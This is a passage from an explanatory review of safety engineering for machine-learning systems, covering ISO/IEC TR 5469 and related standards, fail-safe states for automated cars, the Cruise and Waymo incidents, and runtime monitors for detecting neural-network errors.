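Redundancy with voting combines the answers of several learned components. It depends on the components rarely making the same mistake on the same input. Developers can try to achieve this by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, but TR 5469 describes diversity as too complex for any single measure.

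The note that one pattern is sufficient is therefore true only of systems that meet that pattern's assumptions, which are often hard to meet for a learned component.

### Unchanged principles and a new uncertainty

Two passages in TR 5469 seem to conflict. According to clause 10.1, the architectural principles for safe systems "are not changed by machine learning", but according to clause 8.4.1, using AI in complex environments that are not fully defined creates "a new type of uncertainty" that current functional safety assessments do not cover.

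The two clauses conflict less than the two quotations suggest. Clause 10.1 is about how engineers arrange the parts of a system, while clause 8.4.1 is about what they can know of the parts' performance. The rest of the quoted sentence in clause 10.1 also says that machine learning makes reliability and failure behaviour harder to define and guarantee.

Suppose a learned detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and an independent back-up catches 99% of those misses. Together they miss 1 person in 100,000. But the developers tested the detector in dry weather, and in snow it misses 1 person in 50. With the same back-up, the system then misses 1 person in 5,000, which is 20 times as many. The back-up helps in both kinds of weather, but an assessor who doesn't know about the snow, or the other conditions the detector will meet, can't say how safe the system is.

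Heat or damp may also make a relay wear out faster, but engineers have a short list of such influences and can test relays at the extremes. They have no comparable list for a camera on a public road. The subcommittee suggests extending the statistical assumptions that engineers already use for hardware failures and for software with a long record in service, and calls this "a relatively novel approach".

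The new uncertainty matters much less if a conventional safety function provides all the protection. For equipment that may need its safety function at any moment, IEC 61508 sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour for that function, and this target does not depend on how well the rest of the equipment works. Suppose a light curtain around a robot arm cuts the power whenever anything breaks its beams. If the curtain's failure rate is low enough for continuous use and the arm stops in time, the assessor doesn't have to know how often the learned controller would have moved the arm into someone. The old principles and the old assessment both work in this case. The assessment falls short when the protection depends on a neural network's output, as it does in the warehouse robot.

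### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin objects that TR 5469's concept of AI does not fit adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as the machine or its surroundings change. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. If the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces, for example through battle damage, the system was meant to combine the remaining surfaces and the engines differently so that the pilot could keep flying with normal inputs.

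In the passage Ladkin quotes, AI combines a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses the model to produce outputs such as predictions. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The algorithm contains little knowledge of the application's goals and plays no functional safety role, so engineers can often treat it like a conventional software library.

Ladkin argues that an adaptive controller is nothing like a library. The controller contains the AI and embodies the goals of the application. It sends commands to the machine, whereas the algorithm outputs a prediction, and a wrong command can cause harm. He calls this difference in outputs "irreconcilable".

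The published text is different. Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 describes AI as a model combined with its *parameters*, the numbers that training produces. The parameters hold the knowledge, and the model computes an output from them and the inputs. A model has little knowledge of the application only when it lacks its parameters, and the clause does not include the remark about playing no safety role. Ladkin was probably quoting a draft, since he mentions "the draft TR" and gives a different clause number for one quotation.

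The F-15 fits the published description fairly well. Its network is a formula with adjustable weights that turns sensor readings into corrections to the flight controls. Without the weights, the formula contains nothing about flying, and engineers can use conventional methods to check the code that evaluates it. The weights are the difficult part, as TR 5469 acknowledges for complex networks in general. In both versions, a prediction is only one example of an output. Ladkin accepts this but does not explore the others.

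He is still right that TR 5469 doesn't give adequate guidance on adaptive control, but for other reasons. Some adaptive controllers keep learning while they run. The classification table allows this only at Level D, where the AI has no effect on safety, and a network that steers an aircraft almost certainly does. TR 5469's diagram of an AI system also leaves out feedback loops, as stated in a note beneath it.

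Feedback matters because a controller's output changes its next input. If a network steers a car so that its distance from the centre of the lane grows by 10% at every step, an error of 5 cm becomes 87 cm after 30 steps. A test on 30 unrelated pictures would show only 30 small errors. This problem also affects networks that stopped learning before release, so the omission matters for ordinary automated driving too.

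Ladkin proposes asking whether a model is accurate, whether it can give a chain of reasoning for its answers, and whether the questions put to it have determinate answers. An adaptive controller would have to be accurate on every input within its operating limits. He leaves open what he calls "the big question" of how to turn these properties into an estimate of risk.

### What other documents add

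ISO has published documents for road vehicles that do contain requirements. ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a fault, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Meeting a wheelchair user whom nobody anticipated would be an unknown hazardous scenario. Developers search for such scenarios, and when they find one, they can change the design or restrict where the car drives. Egawa and Mariani point to an annex in the standard that covers the implications for machine learning.

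ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It covers systematic errors and random hardware errors, as classical functional safety does, but also "output insufficiencies" of the AI. A manufacturer can therefore consider a corrupted weight and a gap in the training data in the same analysis. The document focuses on machine learning but does not give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

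PAS 8800 also makes the safety case a continuing task. It has one chapter on how to argue that an AI system is safe and another on measures during operation, including periodic re-evaluation of that argument and renewed validation and approval after retraining. This suits a component whose operating conditions may come to differ from its training data. The document is still current, but ISO marked it "to be revised" on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects, numbered 8800-1 and 8800-2.

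ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to consider machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery that stays within specified limits. For example, if a welding robot learns the quickest path inside a fenced cell, the assessor can assume that its arm may be anywhere in the cell at any time, so what the robot has learned makes little difference to the assessment. The technical report excludes machines whose learning may take them beyond the specified limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, so it would not help with the warehouse robot's network.

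The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, wrote IEEE 7009-2024 for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The standard is meant to provide procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system can fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. If Stolte and colleagues are right that a system is fail-safe only for particular combinations of faults, a grade on this scale means little without a list of the faults it covers. For a learned component, the list would also need to include wrong outputs that occur without a fault.

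Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It names technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", as one way to achieve this. A fail-safe plan is therefore optional, and the requirement does not depend on every system having a safe state. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle legislation.

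As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses, including safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of products such as lifts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, which will succeed TR 5469 and contain requirements. It began as a single document but has been a series since May 2024, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, developers are to use the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged from the original document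 and mentions general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

The third part, which contains the examples, is a committee draft. Voting and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. National standards bodies normally vote on a further draft before a technical specification is published. For Class II technology, the new requirements could replace much case-by-case judgement. Class III technology lacks methods that work, and making the guidance mandatory would not provide them.

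## Whether there is a safe state to fall back to

Fail-safe design requires a machine to have a safe state and to be able to reach it in time. A toaster with a melted fuse, for example, can stay off without hurting anyone. An automated car has no single state that is safe everywhere, so something has to choose one for each situation. That choice often depends on the same learned components that may have caused the failure.

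### Grading the response to a fault

Stolte and colleagues grade a system's response to a fault by asking whether the system is still safe and whether it is still doing its job. For a combination of faults $f$, they define

$$o(f)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system is safe and still provides its specified function}\\ 0 & \text{if it is safe but no longer provides that function}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

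If $o(f)=1$, they also compare the performance still available, $p_a(f)$, with the nominal performance, $p_{nom}$, which people expect of the system when nothing is wrong. This gives four grades.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) \ge p_{nom}$ | One of two pumps stops, and the other can do all the work |
| Fail-degraded | $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$ | An engine's "limp home" mode lets a car finish its trip slowly |
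| Fail-safe | $o(f)=0$ | A lift wedges itself against its rails when its cables break |
| Fail-unsafe | $o(f)=-1$ | A boiler's safety valve rusts shut |

They apply this to a steer-by-wire car, in which electronics alone set the angle of the wheels. A control unit calculates how much torque the steering needs and divides it between two motors, A and B. Suppose, for illustration, that the specification calls for up to 10 newton-metres. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism stops it from applying any torque. Motor A is then fail-safe for this fault, with $o_A(f)=0$.

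If motor B can supply all 10 newton-metres on its own, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only 6, the steering is fail-degraded, as long as 6 is enough to drive safely, perhaps at a lower speed. But if the car needs 7 to get round the next bend, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though the broken motor failed the way its designers intended.

Engineers therefore duplicate the parts whose loss would be dangerous. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) examined a BMW design that was already in road tests. It has two channels that can each control the car, with separate brakes and steering, but only one has a drive unit, because a car that loses only propulsion is still safe. When a channel fails, the switching logic has 200 milliseconds to activate a working one, and a car doing 120 km/h travels about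 7 metres in that time. The car then has to slow down while it asks the driver to take over. If nobody does, it performs an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

### What the grades take for granted

Each grade applies to a named combination of faults. A motor might go limp safely after a short circuit but jam the steering if a bearing seizes. Car engineers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. In a system with 20 possible faults, that assumption covers 20 of roughly a million combinations.

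The assumption is reasonable if faults are rare and independent. If two faults are each present for one hour in 10,000, they coincide for one hour in 100 million. Water in a connector that serves both motors would make the faults coincide far more often.

A learned component causes a different problem, because it can make a system unsafe without any fault. Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is sufficient, that the designers have considered every technological limitation, and that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state, which they write as $o(\emptyset)=1$. But if a car's detector misses a wheelchair user and the car drives towards them, no part is faulty, so $f=\emptyset$, and the true value of $o(\emptyset)$ is $-1$. None of the four grades describes such a system in the way an engineer would need.

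They leave the extension to such cases for future work. They also question whether engineers can sort the faults of a real complex system into discrete combinations. If a detector misses wheelchairs at dusk, less often at noon and hardly ever in snow, it is unclear what would count as a single fault.

Their definition of a safe state still applies, however, because it refers only to unreasonable risk, not to faults. We can ask whether a car has somewhere safe to go, whatever the reason it can't continue.

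### Where a car can stop

Automated cars are usually meant to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The engineering society SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). A draft of ISO 21448 equated this condition with a safe state. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two, and Stolte and colleagues agree, because the risk in a minimal risk condition, though lower than in the alternatives, can still be above the level people accept.

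Kröger and Brettin (2026) say in *Automated vehicles* that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway. But stopping there may be too risky from the start, or become so as traffic changes. They also say that a stop in a live motorway lane is not usually considered safe. In a town, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. A car has almost six times as much kinetic energy at 120 km/h as at 50 km/h, so a stop that is tolerable in a town can be deadly on a motorway.

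Stopping on a level crossing is even more dangerous. A train doing 108 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 metres to stop, and it can't steer around a stopped car. If a car's cameras fail as it rolls onto the rails, driving blind for another ten metres would probably be safer than stopping.

Some engineers therefore accept that a vehicle can be in a safe state while moving. In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues (2018) quote a definition by Reschka and Maurer under which an automated vehicle is in a safe state while it drives within its limits, at a safe speed and distance. They give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, with a parked van hiding two people who are waiting to cross. The safety goal is to approach at an "adequate" speed, which the car has to work out as it drives,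 whereas the designer of a fuse sets its limit in advance.

A vehicle also needs information about its surroundings to stop safely. Brettin and colleagues argue that stopping without analysing the surroundings doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. In an earlier simulation, several of them studied a remotely driven car that loses its radio connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback could be considered unsafe under their assumptions.

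They also describe how both of a car's fallbacks can fail at roadworks. The car reaches a construction site that its automated system can't handle, so a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection fails. The operator can no longer stop the car properly, and the automated system may be unable to do so because the site is outside the conditions it was designed for.

A German research project found a partial way round this with a system called Safe Halt, which Stolte and colleagues use as an example. While everything works, the normal driving system keeps planning an emergency path to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point. If the normal system fails, Safe Halt follows the latest path, and a separate set of sensors watches for obstacles and adjusts the speed. The normal system may then have $o(f)=-1$ while the car as a whole has $o(f)=0$. This works only if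 the stopping place is safe, which Stolte and colleagues assume for the example. Proving that it is safe for a given set of roads and conditions needs further research.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) released a report on a crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian along the road during a manoeuvre meant to get the car out of danger. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

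On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. She fell into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her 0.78 seconds later. A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her only if it had started braking the moment she landed. It started braking 0.25 seconds before the impact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

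After a collision, the car's software estimated which side had been hit and how serious the impact was. Based on those estimates, it selected either an emergency stop or a move into the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The woman was mostly hidden from the lidar, which detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact, so it selected the move into the outermost lane.

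The car braked to a halt, and its left front wheel ran over the woman. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise had a well-developed plan for malfunctions, which ranked five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car had left. In the mildest, the car finished its shift. In the third, it pulled over, and in the worst, it quickly stopped in its lane. This scale would help a car with a broken sensor, but the car was not in any of these states before the crash. It needed to identify what was underneath it.

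A check that compared wheel speeds finally stopped the car. The woman's leg was by the left rear wheel, which began turning at a different speed from the other three. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first touching her. Much like a fuse, the check responded to an abnormal effect without identifying the cause.

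The car had already stopped once, and staying there would have been better. Exponent says an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A rule to stop and stay stopped after any collision would have prevented the car from dragging the woman. But the same rule would leave a car standing in a live motorway lane after a light bump. To avoid both outcomes, a designer has to let the software choose whether to stay or move, and a perception error can then lead to the wrong choice.

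### One car stopping and a fleet stopping

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The article describes videos of driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

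Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), describes no fault in the cars. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person first. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo didn't say how many cars waited or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings don't show how often the arrangement failed.

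A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 5 arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If the lights go out and 24 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 4 a minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue waits 12 minutes.

A single car at an unfamiliar junction can sensibly stop and wait for advice, because other drivers can go round it. Stolte and colleagues point out that whether a safe state is suitable depends on neighbouring systems, such as the other road users who have to adapt to a stopped car. In the power cut, some of these neighbouring systems were cars from the same fleet. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might need to free them in a particular order. This may be difficult if the operators deal with each car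 separately.

The average number of stopped cars doesn't show whether cars stop independently or all at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 is stopped for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars stop independently, an average of one car is stopped at any time, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at a given moment is about one in nine million. If a shared cause stops them all at once, the average is still one, but all 1,000 cars are stopped for one hour in every 1,000. A safety analysis of one car at a time would give the same result in both cases.

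Many cars can also stop together for reasons other than a power cut. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a short news item citing the city's traffic police, reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on the Fourth of July.

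During the December power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This gave the fleet something like a safe state, but a person had to decide to use it. Waymo then began sending all its cars an update with information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer cars should now stop and wait. However, all the cars share the update, so any mistake in it would affect them all at once.

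### A person as the fallback

If the machine can't find a safe state, its designers may hand the problem to a person, who needs time to respond. In the studies that Exponent cites in its analysis for Cruise, attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. At 120 km/h, a car travels 37 to 53 metres before the driver responds to the expected hazard, and about 67 to 100 metres before the driver responds to the unexpected one.

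These are reaction times of people who were already driving. Someone who has handed over the driving also has to look up, take hold of the wheel and work out what is happening, so the figures are closer to a minimum than to a typical takeover time. In Tempe, the operator, whose job was to be ready to take over, took control three seconds after an alert earlier in the trip. At 45 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in that time.

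Better automation can make the person a worse fallback. A driver who has to step in every ten minutes has a reason to keep watching. If the car needs help once in 50,000 km, someone who drives 15,000 km a year will go more than three years between emergencies and then have a few seconds to respond. Kröger and Brettin expect a similar problem in control rooms. After a long period with little to do, an operator suddenly faces a demanding task, possibly at the end of a shift and without a clear picture of the situation, and is more likely to make mistakes.

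A person who responds quickly can also make things worse, like the driver in TR 5469's example who takes over from a car that is correctly driving slowly on black ice. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests giving the supervisor a simulation that shows the likely outcome of each decision. It might have shown this driver the car sliding off the road at normal speed, but the driver would need time to look at it, and the simulation would need to account for the ice. The document says that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough.

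### What a remote operator has to decide

A driverless car has no one at the wheel, so the person who deals with it after a stop may be many kilometres away. Kröger and Brettin looked at this task for privately owned cars, because most earlier work ends once the car has stopped. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and sorted them into three groups:

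- The car can no longer drive properly within its intended conditions, for example because of a power supply failure, a lost radio connection, flash ice or a passenger who grabs the controls.
- It has reached the limits of those conditions, or its sensors no longer provide reliable information.
- Something has happened that the designers did not consider, or considered in a milder form.

Only a few of these reasons are broken parts. Most concern the weather, the road, other people or the designers' assumptions.

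What the operator should do next depends on why the car stopped. If it stopped because of heavy rain, it may be able to continue once the rain stops, but waiting won't fix faulty steering. Under EU rules, the car may leave its stopping place only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. German rules require the operator to check the manoeuvres that the car proposes for rejoining traffic, and to suggest another if the car requests one. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for cases where the problem persists and someone has to remove the car from the road.

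If a car with a partial steering failure stops in a motorway lane, its remote operator can leave it there, where another car may hit it, or try to move it to the hard shoulder at low speed. During the move, the connection may drop, the car may swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin accept that both options can carry an unacceptable risk, and that the choice may then also raise legal problems. The operator relies mainly on data from the car's own sensors, and a problem with those sensors may be why the car stopped.

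To explore such decisions, they held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts and worked through five of the reasons as a series of yes-or-no questions. In most cases, the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. This is expert judgement about a handful of cases, so it can't show how often either outcome would happen. It does suggest that stopping the car may be easier than getting it away again.

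### An alarm that goes silent

Some machines have no safe "off" state even though they never move. Suppose a hospital monitor uses a learned model to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse. If the monitor detects an internal fault and shuts down, it is silent, just as it is when the patient is well, so the nurses have no reason to come.

Stolte and colleagues point out that if a system normally produces output all the time, sudden silence indicates that it has switched itself off. A system that rarely acts, such as a car's electronic stability control, usually needs a warning light so that the driver knows it has shut down. The hospital could make a shutdown noticeable by having the monitor send a steady signal to the nurses' station, where a separate device sounds a tone if the signal stops.

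This old, simple technique makes the shutdown noticeable, but the patient is safe only if someone can take over the monitoring. If each check takes 3 minutes, a nurse can check four patients in 12 minutes and repeat the round every 15 minutes. Six patients take 18 minutes, so the nurse falls behind. If one server runs all the monitors on the ward, they may also go silent together, leaving the nurses in the same position as Waymo's remote staff.

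### Machines that can simply stop

For many machines, stopping is safe and causes little disruption. When a robot arm works inside a fenced cell, a switch on the gate can cut the power and brakes can hold the arm still, whether or not a learned component planned its movements.

Deciding when to stop is also easier when stopping causes little disruption. If false alarms halt the robot five times a day for two minutes each, the factory loses 10 minutes, or about 1% of a 16-hour working day. The engineers can therefore set the robot to stop at the slightest doubt. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had an incentive to make its system less quick to brake, because needless hard braking is itself dangerous on a road.

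Stopping immediately is not always safe, even in a factory. A robot arm that has pinned a maintenance worker against a wall should move away instead of freezing, and a robot carrying a ladle of molten metal may have to put it down before stopping. But engineers can list such cases in advance far more easily than the situations a car may meet on a public road, because they control who enters the robot's work area and what the robot handles.

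Vehicles can also be almost as easy to stop safely as the robot if they are slow and keep to the right places. Bagschik and colleagues describe an unmanned vehicle that follows roadworkers along a motorway's hard shoulder at up to 6.5 mph. It already drives where other vehicles would go to stop, and at that speed it can stop within a few metres. Even with a safe place to stop, the specification still has to be right. Their analysis found hazards without any electronic failure, because unclear responsibilities among the workers could lead someone to switch on unmanned driving in a forbidden situation.

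For faster vehicles, Brettin and colleagues propose that a car should enter a road only if a dedicated system could bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition there, even after it loses its connection to the operator. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that a car should stay off a road where an emergency stop would be unacceptable, even if it is able to drive there. This restores the second condition of fail-safe design but reduces the area where the car can operate. A motorway without a shoulder might be off limits, and a route over a level crossing would need a car that can get clear of the rails whatever has failed.

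## Whether the system can detect its own failure

A safe place to stop only helps if something triggers the stop in time. In a fuse, the dangerous current itself triggers it. When a neural network that processes camera images misses a pedestrian, its output still arrives on time, in the right format and often with high confidence. Engineers call this a silent failure. Catching one requires a monitor that checks for signs of a wrong output and triggers a fallback.

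Conventional monitors can still catch some failures in AI-enabled systems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains that monitors for classical software use rules to catch hardware errors, crashes and departures from the intended operating conditions. A computer that runs a neural network can have all of these problems too. But predicting that the network's answer is wrong is a different task, because the answer may not break any rule.

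### The reject option

The simplest monitor is the reject option, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low. The model then answers fewer cases, but its remaining answers can be much more accurate.

A classifier usually calculates its confidence with the softmax function. If it gives scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ to the $K$ classes it knows, its confidence in class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

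A cat-or-dog classifier that gives "cat" a score of 6 and "dog" a score of 1 is 99.3% confident in "cat". Its confidence in the two classes always adds up to 100%, so it cannot assign any to "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains features that happen to distinguish cats from dogs.

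Confidence is lowest near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Varshney considers low confidence a reasonable sign of doubt where there are many training samples, because the boundary then lies where the classes really overlap. Where there are few or no samples, the boundary's position depends on the family of functions the developers chose, and the distance from it is "fairly meaningless".

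The crude pedestrian detector described earlier, which divides an object's height by its width and reports a pedestrian if the ratio $r$ exceeds 2, has this problem. Suppose its confidence that the object is a pedestrian is $1/(1+e^{-5(r-2)})$. For a dustbin with a ratio of 1.5, its confidence that there is no pedestrian is 92%. For a wheelchair user with a ratio of 1.3, that confidence rises to 97%, because 1.3 is further below 2. Any confidence threshold that rejects the wrong answer for the wheelchair user also rejects the correct answer for the dustbin.

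Varshney's remedy is to send every rare combination of features to a person. But then something has to recognise that the combination is rare.

### Calibration and ensembles

A model's confidence can also be too high across its answers. A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, which developers choose using data held out from training. Dividing by 2.5 reduces the cat's 99.3% to 88%.

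With two classes, this correction never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so the detector would still give higher confidence for the wheelchair user than for the dustbin. Calibration is also an average, so the model can be wrong nearly every time about a group that hardly appears in the data and still look well calibrated.

Another approach is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If two networks both give "cat" 50%, the picture is probably ambiguous. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the training data have not settled the question. The average is 50% in both cases, so engineers split the uncertainty into two parts:

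$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{average uncertainty within each network} + \text{disagreement between networks}.$$

The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. It comes entirely from uncertainty within each network for the ambiguous picture, and entirely from disagreement between the networks for the other. Disagreement is the better warning of an unfamiliar input.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off, which avoids training several networks. Mohseni and colleagues cite a version for a steering network that needed 128 runs for each estimate. If the runs took 10 milliseconds each and happened one after another, a car doing 120 km/h would travel 43 metres before the estimate was ready.

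Networks trained on the same pictures can also make the same mistake. Li and colleagues add that more training data reduces how much the networks can disagree, but not how many unfamiliar things exist in the world. They tested a related method, which treats the weights in a network's last layer as uncertain, on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. The method became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grew.

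### Monitoring inputs, activations and outputs

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes monitors that track a model's inputs, internal behaviour and outputs.

An input monitor can check whether operating conditions, such as speed, rain and time of day, are within permitted limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that this may overlook failures within those limits. For example, the system may fail to recognise a wheelchair user crossing at noon in dry weather. Checking each condition separately also misses combinations absent from the training data. If the data include heavy rain at 15°C and dry days at −5°C, freezing rain is within both the rain and temperature limits, even though the model was never trained on it.

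Other input monitors compare the whole image with the training data. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. However, a deliberate change too small for a person to see can mislead the main network without making the image look unusual.

Monitors of internal activations use the numbers that the network calculates just before its final answer. One type draws a box around the values that occurred in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance. If $e(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how much they normally vary, the squared distance to the nearest class is

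$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

If a single activation typically varies by 2, a value 6 away from its average has a distance of 3. If it typically varies by 0.1, a value 0.6 away has a distance of 6.

These monitors can only use the features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs in training, and its activations for the two largely overlapped. A monitor based on this distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

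Output monitors compare a system's output with known limits, another model's output or the system's own earlier outputs. Dario and colleagues mention checks for labels that flip and objects that disappear. Such a check could have raised an alarm seconds before the Tempe crash, because the system kept changing its label for the woman, but it would miss a mistake that stays the same.

Traditional safety monitors often use a second source of information to work out what the machine is doing, and then apply a rule. Dario and colleagues say such monitors are particularly hard to build for computer vision, where there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Developers can train another network to predict when the main one is wrong, but under TR 5469 they should then consider how independent the two networks are.

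TR 5469 lists four points to consider when developing a monitor, which amount to these questions:

1. What types of fault does it detect?
2. How do those faults show themselves while the system is running?
3. How well do different monitors perform on benchmarks?
4. What intervention follows, and does it deal with the resulting hazard as well as the fault?

For the missed wheelchair user, the second question is the hardest, because there may be nothing to see.

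### Detecting drift

A drift detector analyzes many inputs together. Suppose an input monitor normally flags 5% of images. In 1,000 independent images, it would flag about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it flags 80, something has probably changed, even if no single image proves it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the rate of unfamiliar inputs over time could reveal a drop in performance.

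This suits gradual or lasting changes, such as a new season or a replacement sensor, that a service visit or retraining can address. It won't stop a car for a wheelchair user who appears in only one of 1,000 frames. The images must also be reasonably independent, since 1,000 frames from one wet afternoon may all be unusual for the same reason.

Drift detectors that monitor only inputs also miss concept drift. In the earlier example of the faster machine arm, the sensor readings would look normal although the right answers had changed. To detect this change, engineers need to find out the right answers, for example by checking a sample of decisions by hand or studying incident reports.

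### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting such inputs is only a stand-in for detecting errors, and often a poor one. In one demonstration, a network classified 94% of ordinary test photos correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as they brightened the photos in three steps. It isn't clear at which step the photos become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every photo at the first step would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

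They then asked how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from outside the familiar set. They tested two networks on three familiar sets of images, each paired with nine unfamiliar sets, for a total of 54 combinations. Some unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, some were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and some contained deliberate attacks. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, and it missed more with altered images and attacks.

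The percentage depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 60 of 1,000 familiar images wrong and also sees 1,000 images of new objects, which it is bound to get wrong. The perfect detector catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. New objects may be much rarer in service. If there are only 10, the detector catches 10 of 70 errors, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues therefore judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the input is. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, uses the same standard. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the results depended on which standard they used. They also found that one monitor caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, when they fitted it only to training images that the network classified correctly.

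### When detection is provably possible

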